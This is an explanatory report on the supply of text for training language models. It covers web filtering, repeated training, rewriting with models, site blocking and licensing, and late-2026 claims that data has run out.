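The archive stores pages as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. An extraction program has to pick out the main text and leave behind menus, adverts and code. The choice of program affects how well models trained on the text perform. Small models trained on the output of a careful extractor scored 24.1 on a set of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while those trained on the text that Common Crawl itself extracts scored 20.7.

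A language detector then removes pages that do not seem to be in English, and simple rules remove spam, very short pages and repetitive pages. Another program removes duplicates. Finally, a quality classifier scores each remaining page, and Li and colleagues kept the top 10 percent.

| Stage | Share of pages left | Tokens left (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 100% | 240 |
| After language detection and rules | 19.9% | about 31 |
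| After removing duplicates | 13.7% | not published |
| After the quality classifier | 1.4% | 3.8 |
| Without the remaining exact duplicates | | about 2 |
| Without near-duplicates either | | about 1 |

The figure of 31 trillion is extrapolated from a random sample of 670 million tokens. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the same steps on that sample in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, and 13 percent of the tokens survived the language detector and the rules. All the steps together left 2.1 percent of the sample rather than 1.6, probably because a small sample contains fewer duplicates.

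The language detector alone would cut the pool to 68 trillion tokens. It removes non-English text regardless of quality, so a company training a multilingual model could use some of the other 172 trillion. About 7 percent of the English text in the sample remained after all the steps. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock assumed that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of web text after removing duplicates.

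The last two rows of the table cover duplicates still in the released dataset. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each part of the pool separately, so copies in different parts survived. The dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, of which about 1 trillion are distinct, so a model that goes through it once trains on the same text almost four times on average.

The classifier is a simple program that scores a page by its words and pairs of words. Li and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 examples of good text and the same number of random web pages. The good examples were instructions with answers, largely written by AI, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. "High quality" in this dataset therefore means something like "resembles a clear explanation". They chose these examples because models trained on pages that resembled them did better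 on tests than models trained on pages that resembled Wikipedia.

The classifier's threshold works like a cut-off grade in mining. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when Li and colleagues kept the top 10 percent of pages, 39.8 with the top 15 percent and 38.7 with the top 20 percent. Doubling the number of pages kept lowered the score by 2.3 points. But these models had plenty of text at every threshold, so they could not benefit from more.

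### When a looser filter is better

Mohri and colleagues tested what happens when text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. They made five filtered versions of their sample, ranging from a mild filter to the full process, and trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered text. They repeated the text during training for as long as repetition helped.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did best on filtered text, with no sign that this would change. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues then added web pages with their words in random order, which improved a large enough model. Their explanation is that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large model can learn from that without getting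 worse at normal sentences.

Filtering still helps at present scales. Mohri and colleagues estimated that it would take about 10^30 training operations before using all 240 trillion tokens worked better than using only the 31 trillion that survive the simple rules. That is 2,000 times the largest training run they knew of, and ten times the size projected by 2030 in one forecast. They tested only one kind of model, on samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

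The best threshold therefore depends on how much computing power a developer has for each token of text. Loosening the filter enough to expand the usable stock eightfold, from 3.8 trillion to 31 trillion tokens, would delay full use by about 2.4 years if datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Accepting the whole pool, with no filter, would add another 2.3 years.

### Text that the extractors missed

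The choice of extraction program also affects which pages survive. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the DataComp-LM steps on the output of three extractors. Of the pages that survived with any extractor, 61 percent survived with only one.

They therefore combined the results. In their largest experiment this raised the yield from 386 billion to 662 billion tokens, a gain of 71 percent, or 58 percent after another round of removing duplicates. Scores on the usual set of tests hardly changed, but the score on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, fell from 52.9 to 50.8. Loosening the filter on a single extractor to get about as much text lowered it to 47.4.

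Using three extractors together enlarges the usable stock without new crawling. A 58 percent increase delays full use by about half a year at the same growth rate. A fourth extractor would probably add less, unless it worked very differently from the other three.

PDF files are a larger source, because the DataComp-LM pool contains only text from HTML pages. The FinePDFs dataset has about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) explains why much of this text had been missing from web crawls. Common Crawl used to store only about the first megabyte of any file. That is enough for almost every web page, but in a 2021 crawl the limit cut short 23 percent of the PDFs, which held 63 percent of the text. Two common extraction programs recovered at most 11 percent of that text from the fragments.

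Foppiano's employer, the foundation that runs Common Crawl, raised the limit to 5 megabytes in March 2025. He calculated that the new limit would still have cut short files holding 30 percent of the text. FinePDFs instead downloaded the truncated files again from the original websites, recovering 53.5 percent of them.

PDF text is both plentiful and useful. Academic PDFs supplied 805 billion of the about 6 trillion training tokens for *Olmo 3* (2025), a model whose developers published its training data. The developers used 83 percent of the PDF text they had collected, but only 55 percent of their web text. Recovering text from PDFs resembles reserve growth in a known oil field, since the documents were already on the web. It can continue until developers have downloaded and converted all the files that still exist.

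### Training on the same text again

Once developers have used all the text that passes their filters, they can train on it again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens, and found that training on the same text for up to four epochs was almost as good as training on fresh text. Further epochs helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

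Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put a value on each repeated token. They trained one model several times over the same text, and found how much fresh text another model of the same size needed to do equally well in a single pass. Then

value of a repeated token = (equivalent fresh tokens − unique tokens) / (training tokens − unique tokens)

Suppose a model trained four times on the same 1 trillion tokens performs as well as one trained once on 3.4 trillion different tokens. The 3 trillion repeated tokens replaced 2.4 trillion new ones, so each repeated token was worth 0.8 of a new one on average.

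In the experiments, tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. With repeated tokens at half value, five epochs are equivalent to three times the original text, and ten epochs to 5.5 times. Epoch AI's allowance for repetition of up to fivefold is therefore reasonable for heavily overtrained models and generous for others. Overtraining uses up text faster, but it also lets developers repeat it more often.

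Repetition also has a limit that more computing power can't overcome. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predicted that a model with 164 million parameters, trained for 5.3 epochs, would give the best result. Beyond that point, a larger model or more epochs made the result worse. These are tiny models, and the exact numbers may not hold for large ones.

Most of this evidence comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, which saves computing power. All leading models now work this way, according to *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel 2026), a lecture by a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues 2026) found that repetition harms such models sooner. Small dense models could be trained on the same text eight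 times with little harm, but mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four. At 32 they did worse than dense models, although they did better on fresh text.

This suggests that estimates based on dense models overstate the gain from repetition for the companies closest to running out of text. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, partly remedies this by making it harder for the model to memorize its text. With enough dropout, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after 64 repetitions, though no method matched fresh text.

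Jha and colleagues also compared repetition with a looser filter. In small models, training once on unfiltered text worked better than 32 passes through strictly filtered text. They thought a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

Repeating text in training gets more from each token without adding to the stock of text. The gain is largely one-time, because a company that already trains for four or five epochs has taken most of it.

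### The 200-million-token experiment

In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about the amount the standard ratio gives for a model with 10 million parameters.

They began with the ordinary method, training larger models for more epochs. This soon stopped working because the models memorized the text instead of learning patterns that applied to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

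Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorizing. The largest models did best with more than 30 times the usual amount, and with this change, performance kept improving as models got larger. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions, since each learns somewhat different things from the same text.

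Kim and colleagues expressed the gains as data efficiency, meaning how many times more text the ordinary method would need to do equally well.

| Method | Best result actually trained | Estimated limit with unlimited computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Stronger weight decay and averaging several models | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

A gain of 5.17 means that the ordinary method would need about 1.03 billion tokens to match the improved method's results with 200 million. No one has achieved this in practice, because the figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. The 3.75 figure comes from five trained models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Both gains are in addition to any from repetition, since the ordinary method already used four to eight epochs.

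The improved method requires less text. If datasets otherwise grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, a 3.75-fold reduction would delay full use of the available text by 1.5 years, and a 5.17-fold reduction by 1.9 years.

Developers probably could not afford this at full scale. Each of the five models was 140 times as large as the standard ratio recommends for its text. At the same proportions, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would require five models with 105 trillion parameters each. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict that the gains will persist, but Llama 3's dataset is more than 9,000 times larger. To make the result cheaper to run, they trained a single model with 300 million parameters partly on text generated by eight such models together, and it kept 83 percent of the gain from averaging.

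Versions of the idea that need less compute may be enough in practice. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), stronger weight decay alone reduced the measured harm from repeating text by about 70 percent. It made models slightly worse when they saw each token only once, so developers have reason to use it only when text is scarce.

### How much better datasets have helped

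In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared how much progress came from datasets and how much came from models. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public dataset, then trained models using combinations of recipe and dataset. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and heavily filtered selection from the web.

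The 2025 dataset gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency over the 2019 one, meaning that a model trained on it needed a twelfth of the computing power to reach the same test scores. Better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give.

The better dataset reduces the amount of text needed by a smaller factor, about 3.5, because the optimal dataset size grows only with the square root of computing power.

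Patel and Han gave several reasons for caution. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a two-millionth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A small model can hold little, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do well with almost any useful text. Mohri and colleagues' findings support this. Patel and Han's tests were also mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which may undervalue some datasets. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han also thought that model recipes had mattered by making very large training runs possible, an effect their experiment could not measure.

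Most of the datasets are selections from the same Common Crawl, which is the most important caveat for exhaustion dates. Better selection gets more from each token kept, but usually by discarding others, and selection from a fixed collection can't keep improving forever. The 12-fold gain is therefore poor evidence that there will be another in the next six years.

In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl argues that open projects should devote at least 80 percent of their computing power to selecting, filtering and generating text, partly because a good dataset remains useful after newer models have replaced the ones trained on it. He cites gains of 6 to 9 times from this work.

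### Rewriting old text

Developers can also produce new tokens by having a language model rewrite existing pages. The model might turn a rambling forum post into a clear explanation, or an article into questions and answers, while keeping the facts the same.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tried this on pages that quality filters normally discard. They started with web text that had passed the simple rules and had a 70-billion-parameter model rewrite all of it. They then mixed the best tenth of the rewritten pages with the best tenth of the originals. About 82 percent of the rewritten text came from pages the usual filter would have discarded. The table gives the results for 7-billion-parameter models.

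| Training text | Average on 22 tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best tenth of the pages | 42.0 | 32.6 |
| Best tenth of a pool twice as large | 42.5 | 35.6 |
| Best tenth of the pages plus rewritten pages | 44.5 | 44.7 |

Rewriting helped more than using twice as much raw web text. The gain was smaller in smaller models, at 1.0 point with 1 billion parameters and 1.3 points with 3 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model needed adjusted proportions in the mix to gain 1.3 points, since equal parts gave only 0.2. Rewritten text alone was worse than the best original text.

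The gain may have come from the rewriting model, which was far larger than the models that learned from it and had been trained on an enormous amount of text. A company building the world's largest model has no larger one to do the rewriting. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Wang and Renda, 2026) provides the best evidence against this explanation. Wang and Renda had models rewrite their own training text, then trained new models of the same size on the results. The new models beat the best ones trained on natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. In another experiment, a model with 22 billion parameters, trained with a tenth of the rewriting model's compute, predicted text from several kinds of website better than the rewriting model did.

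Researchers disagree about whether rewriting can make poor pages useful. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese text, rewriting raised a model's score by 3.4 points when the original pages were good but by only 0.5 when they were poor. Nguyen and colleagues used only pages that had passed some rule-based checks and kept only the best rewrites, which may explain their better results. Results also depend on the model that does the rewriting. In *RePro* (2025), a model trained specially for the task produced text that, once filtered, beat the best original text even when used alone, though combining the two worked best.

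Companies already use rewriting on a large scale. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text and 1.9 trillion of rewritten text, according to *Nemotron-H* (2025), so rewriting added 43 percent to the original. Tramel calculates that generating that much rewritten text with a 12-billion-parameter model takes only about 15 percent of the computing power needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole dataset.

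Rewriting is best understood as getting more from each human-written token, because a faithful rewrite adds no facts to the original. Developers can take it further than plain repetition. Tramel reports that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, did at least as well with ten different rewrites of a text as with ten passes through one rewrite. But he cites experiments in which models stopped improving when all the rewriting was in one style. Each new rewrite has to differ in some useful way, and the number of useful ways to restate a fact is limited.

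### Training on model output

The best-known warning about AI-written text is "model collapse". In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Over the generations, rare material disappeared and the output became less varied.

In a simplified case, one page in 10,000 mentions a certain village, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the model generates 10,000 pages, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the village. A new model trained only on those pages would then never learn about it, and neither would any later model in the chain. Common subjects survive this process, but rare ones eventually disappear by chance.

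This kind of collapse depends on each generation of text replacing the last. Tramel cites a study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also from 2024, in which adding generated text to the human text, while keeping the latter, prevented the collapse. Developers who rewrite web pages similarly keep the originals in their training data. Each rewrite also starts from a human document, so a page about an obscure village leads to another page about that village.

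How developers produce the text also matters. In more than 1,000 training runs that Tramel attributes to Kang and colleagues (2025), training on rewritten web pages did not make models worse, but training on a large share of textbook-style text composed by a model did. Text written entirely by models was no better than ordinary web pages. Models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text did best, reaching a given level of performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

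These results concern text that developers generate deliberately and can label. Web crawls also pick up a growing amount of unlabeled AI-written text. Mohri and colleagues expect this share to rise and think it is unclear whether such text will do harm. Their own results are of little help on this question, because the DataComp-LM pool ends before 2023 and probably contains very little AI-written text.

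## Access to text: blocking, licensing, digitizing and paying for new data

A website's owner can shrink the stock of text available to AI developers by editing robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) may visit the site. Until 2023 few owners used it to restrict AI companies' crawlers.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how quickly this changed. For the Data Provenance Initiative, a research collective, they audited about 14,000 web domains whose text appears in three training datasets drawn from Common Crawl. Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most tokens, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. They collected monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

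| Tokens from sites that fully block at least one AI organization | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites in the three datasets | about 1% | 5 to 7% |
| Largest sites | under 3% | 20 to 33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

These figures overstate the loss to any single developer, because a site counts as restricted if it blocks any of the organizations in the audit. Owners of the largest sites in one dataset, C4, had closed 25.9 percent of those sites' tokens to OpenAI, 13.3 percent to Anthropic and 4.1 percent to Meta. Many owners had probably never heard of the smaller companies' crawlers. Some had blocked crawler names that Anthropic did not recognize as its own, but not its real crawler.

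Terms of service restricted about 45 percent of C4, with a margin of error of 15 points, far more than robots.txt did. Most crawlers cannot read such terms and do not obey them.

### Blocking in late 2026

Longpre and colleagues expected the restricted share of all tokens to rise by another 2 to 4 points by April 2025. That forecast was roughly right. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) checked a different web dataset against robots.txt files from January 2025 and had to remove 8 percent of its tokens.

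Blocking has since grown more slowly. TechnologyChecker analyzed figures from the internet company Cloudflare and found that the share of robots.txt files that fully block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, rose from 7.15 to 8.11 percent in the year to September 2026. The share that explicitly allow it tripled, from 2.51 to 7.69 percent.

The newest count is AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026), which covers the 10,000 most popular websites. Of the 6,368 sites whose robots.txt it could read, 17.8 percent blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 16.8 percent blocked GPTBot. AnswerIndex first published 25.2 percent for GPTBot. Four days later it stopped counting sites that had refused to show their robots.txt, and this change alone lowered the figure by a third.

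Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from September 2026, has a much higher total. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, found that 12.7 percent of 11,100 popular sites named an AI crawler in a blocking rule and another 27.2 percent blocked every crawler. A site that blocks every crawler would normally block OpenAI's search crawler too, but AnswerIndex found that only 6.7 percent of sites blocked that crawler. The two surveys must have classified sites differently or sampled very different ones.

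Popular sites are also unlike the rest of the web. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. Most of the difference came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. In August or September 2026, it added an opt-out to its customers' robots.txt files by default. Without that default, the Czech figure would be about 0.8 percent.

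All these surveys count sites, but only the audit and Fan's study measured tokens. Tokens matter more for estimating how long the supply of data will last, because the websites of a thousand small shops may hold less text than that of one newspaper.

### Requests, technical blocks and legal bars

A site can use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to collect its text, but crawlers can ignore the request. Opting out removes text only for developers who comply, and usually only from future crawls, since Common Crawl keeps the pages it collected before a site opted out. *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss language model, applied the opt-outs of January 2025 retroactively to pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8 percent of its English tokens and 4 percent of its tokens in other languages.

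Complying with opt-outs seems to do little harm to a model's general knowledge. Fan and colleagues trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on all the text and another of the same size without the opted-out sites. The first averaged 42.5 on ten tests and the second 42.8. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6. The removals had little effect partly because other sites republish the same articles. In a separate experiment, however, leaving out medical publishers weakened the model's medical knowledge. All the models in the main comparison were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the comparison tested the loss of particular sources rather than a shortage of text. According to a workshop report from the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards, one AI company thought there were "plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opted out.

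A technical block works whether or not the crawler follows the site's instructions. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20 percent of web domains and can refuse to deliver a page to a crawler it identifies. The company announced in *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, that from September 15, 2026 it would block training crawlers by default on new customers' pages that carry advertisements. Customers who block training would also block crawlers used for both training and search, including Google's, unless they chose otherwise.

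Technical blocks affect developers unequally. Cloudflare counted 416 billion blocked requests from AI crawlers between July 1 and early December 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. Many of those requests were probably repeats, so the count can't be converted into lost tokens. Few site owners want to disappear from Google's search results, and Cloudflare found that Google could see 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic or Meta.

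The law can bar developers from using text they have already copied, but the rules vary by country. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners can reserve it for online text by means such as a machine-readable notice, and the EU's AI Act requires developers to respect these reservations. A line in robots.txt can therefore have legal force in the EU, though courts disagree about the details. A Dutch court ruled that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient, and Lawenda notes that it is unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision.

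Two European cases may soon clarify the law. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice considers a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He argues that the mining exception usually covers training, but only on lawfully obtained text, which excludes pirate sites, according to the summary in KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on December 17, 2026 in a case about a dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images.

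The data-runway formula roughly estimates how far each barrier could move an exhaustion date, assuming that datasets grow 2.4-fold a year and the percentages above hold for the whole stock.

| Barrier | Text lost | Full use comes earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Developer obeys robots.txt | 8% | 5 weeks |
| Courts enforce all terms of service | 45% | 8 months |
| Developer sees OpenAI's share of pages instead of Google's | 69% | 1.3 years |

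The largest effect comes from a difference between companies, which a single date for the whole industry leaves out.

### Licensing

A developer can pay for permission to use text. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to users' posts, and OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper publisher News Corp more than $250 million over five years. Liu and Duan (2026), a business school professor and a consultant, report these prices in *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌* ("Of AI's three inputs, ordinary companies hold only one card"). The number of tokens in each deal is undisclosed, so outsiders can't calculate a price per token.

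Much of the licensed text was already on the public web, so a license may add little to the total supply of text while making a developer's access more secure and more up to date. It can also leave competitors with less text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found news sites that blocked every popular AI crawler except that of the one company they had a deal with.

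Training does not use up text, so sharing it would create the most value, but Liu and Duan point out that an owner can earn more by restricting it. They suggest a patent-like rule under which owners of some kinds of data would have to open them to others after a fixed period. If a government adopted this, the usable stock would grow even if no one wrote anything new.

### Scanning printed books

Many printed books have never been online, so developers have begun to buy and scan them. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors, that training on books was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a license. He held that scanning printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that he treated the company's central library of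 pirated copies separately and did not excuse it.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Jordan Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). Because the case was settled, it created no rule about training, but it makes buying and scanning books look much safer for a developer than downloading pirated copies.

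The law on AI training remains unsettled. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which had used material derived from the publisher's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Mills takes it to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licenses exists or is emerging. Each new licensing deal would then be an argument against using similar text without a license. Mills's reading goes too far, because the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the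 question as open in early November.

Anthropic has not disclosed how many tokens it got from scanning books. If a typical book has 100,000 words, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. Even 100 million books would contain 12.5 trillion. Books may be more useful per token than web pages, but scanning them cannot add much to the total.

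### Customers' data

Companies that run chatbots receive what their customers type and upload, which no crawler can reach. The amounts are undisclosed but could be large. If 500 million people each typed 100 words a day, the company would receive about 23 trillion tokens a year, roughly 1.5 times the size of Llama 3's dataset. Most of it would be short, repetitive or private, and the company would have to exclude text from anyone who had refused permission.

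Business customers have the more valuable documents and more power to refuse their use in training. Many want contracts that bar the AI company from keeping any of their data, so their text may never enter the stock of training data.

### Chinese-language text

A stock of text that is ample for the world can be small for one group of developers. Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and English about 49 percent, according to figures from the tracking firm W3Techs cited in Stan (2026), *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*.

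If Epoch AI's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens divides between languages in the same proportions, about 3.9 trillion tokens are Chinese and 147 trillion are English. Suppose one developer trains only on Chinese and another only on English, and both start with 1 trillion tokens and multiply their datasets by 2.4 each year.

| | Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Time to full use |
|---|---|---|
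| Chinese only | 3.9 | 1.6 years |
| English only | 147 | 5.7 years |

The assumption is crude because W3Techs counts websites rather than words, and a great deal of Chinese writing is in apps. The owners of WeChat and Douyin, two of the largest apps, do not share their data with other developers, so a company that owned such an app could have far more Chinese text than its competitors. Some publishers have also begun to forbid AI training on their text.

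No real developer trains only on Chinese, and Chinese companies can also use English text. So the shortage of Chinese text is more likely to make their models weaker on subjects covered mainly in Chinese, such as local law, than to stop them from building larger models.

In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robotics. Much of this is probably industrial data rather than prose, so the plan may do more for specialized models than for the supply of ordinary Chinese text. But a government can order state bodies to release records that no company could buy.

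### Depue's case for a data megaproject

In July 2026 Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the whole industry needs an effort of this kind. He titled his essay *A Stargate for Data*, after the vast data-center construction program. Depue calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy" that developers have nearly used up. He expects progress to depend increasingly on unpublished knowledge, such as how an accountant handles an odd case or how a company fixes a machine. Better algorithms can get more out of existing text, he argues, but they cannot supply information it doesn't contain.

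Depue estimates that spending on outside data suppliers is about $7 billion a year and expects it to exceed $100 billion by 2030. Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade material for AI training, reportedly has revenue of $2 billion. Depue would start by listing missing knowledge and work backward from what a 2030 model would still do badly. Developers could then license datasets, buy whole companies for their records, or persuade firms to stop deleting files.

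The $100 billion forecast is an extrapolation, and spending would have to grow about fourteenfold by 2030 to reach it. Depue expects this mainly because he thinks data matters as much as computing power, on which companies already spend far more. He also credits data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, but he doesn't measure how much it contributed.

This money also wouldn't buy much text. If experts wrote for a low rate of 10 cents a word, $7 billion would pay for 88 billion tokens and $100 billion for 1.25 trillion. The larger amount is 0.4 percent of Epoch AI's effective stock and would delay full use of that stock by less than two days. Depue's case therefore depends on the new text being far more useful per token than a web page. That is plausible for a description of a medical procedure that nobody has written down, but much less plausible for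 another essay on a familiar subject.

Readers raised other objections below the essay. One argued that as private data becomes scarcer, the companies that own it will demand more for it or refuse to sell, since selling would give everyone else their advantage. This reader preferred models that learn while working inside a customer's own systems, without sending anything back to the developer. Another pointed out that a fruit fly learns to avoid an odor after a single shock, so the need for so much data may be a flaw in current methods.

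The experiments on repetition and averaging give some support to the view that models can learn more from less data. Liu and Duan add that generated data works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Depue's argument is strongest in fields where neither method applies, because the knowledge isn't written down and mistakes are slow or expensive to detect.

### Text that exists, text within reach and text a developer may use

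Mining statistics list ore on closed land separately, but the published estimates for text make no deduction for restricted access. Epoch AI based all its published exhaustion dates for public text on how much text exists. Its main forecasts leave out private messages, which brings them closer to what a developer can obtain, but they still include every page that Google indexes, whether or not OpenAI's crawler can open it. Depue's figure of 300 trillion tokens is the same kind of estimate. Only the estimate for Common Crawl, 130 trillion tokens before adjustment, measures text that any developer can obtain, though the right to download a page does not always include the right to train on it.

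None of these estimates measures how much text a developer may lawfully use, which would vary by country and by the licenses a company holds. Subtracting 8 percent for robots.txt would leave 276 trillion of the 300 trillion tokens, and subtracting 45 percent for terms of service would leave 165 trillion. Courts have not decided which deduction, if either, is right.

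## What had happened to AI pretraining by late 2026

Some well-known people in AI have said that the text has already run out. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told a conference in Vancouver that the field had reached "peak data" because "there's only one internet" (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Cofounder Says 'Peak Data' Reached*). On one of his slides, he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He predicted that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end".

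Sutskever gave no date, and he expected methods to change and AI to keep improving. He said that existing data could still take models further. He also suggested ways around the limit, such as having models generate new data or evaluate several answers before settling on one (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*).

The comparison with oil is loose. Peak oil refers to yearly output, while Sutskever meant that computing power was growing and the supply of text was not. The Decoder wrote that he was probably concerned about the limited knowledge in the data. The supply of text does grow, by up to 10 percent a year in Epoch AI's forecast, but much more slowly than datasets, which more than double each year.

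Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, went further in January 2025. He said in an interview that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened "basically last year". He expected developers to turn to AI-generated data, which he thought would make models more likely to state falsehoods. *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) compared his claim with Epoch AI's forecast but gave the forecast's range as 2028 to 2032, although the range began in 2026.

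Three things that are easy to confuse could each have happened without the others. The largest datasets could have reached the size of the available stock of text, pretraining could have stopped improving models, or AI progress as a whole could have stalled.

### How large the datasets became

In the summer of 2024 the largest known training dataset had 15 trillion tokens, or 5 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock of public text. For Musk's claim to be true of public text, some company would have had to train secretly on a dataset twenty times as large, or about seven times as large if the stock is at the low end of Epoch AI's range. His claim is more defensible if "human knowledge" means only books, papers, code and the best web pages, which came to about 11 trillion tokens by the 2022 count.

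Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest datasets that developers disclosed in 2025. Alibaba's earlier models had generated some of that text, so the human-written part was smaller. Meta reported more than 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4, but that total included images and video.

Qwen3 came out a year after Llama 3 with a dataset 2.4 times as large, which matches the annual growth factor in the 2024 forecast. If the largest dataset kept growing at that rate from 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, it would reach 400 trillion early in 2028. The newer figure therefore does not change the forecast's median date.

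OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their datasets, so the size of the largest one today must be extrapolated. The table starts from the size of Qwen3's dataset and applies growth rates that Epoch AI has published at various times.

| Growth a year | Largest dataset in December 2026 (trillion tokens) | Share of a 300-trillion stock |
|---|---|---|
| ×1.9 | about 100 | 33% |
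| ×2.4 | about 145 | 49% |
| ×2.7 | about 175 | 59% |
| ×3.7 | about 290 | 97% |

Most of these rates leave a good deal of text unused, but at the highest one, all of it would have been used by about now. Growth may also have slowed as companies spent more on other kinds of training. Even a published total would not show whether the text had run out, because the forecast was about text that people wrote, and the total could include generated text, images and several copies of the same page.

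### OpenAI's record of prediction loss

Much better evidence on whether pretraining stopped improving came on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining alone. Pachocki wrote that he was giving competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood because the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. He wants developers to use this measure of prediction when they agree on limits.

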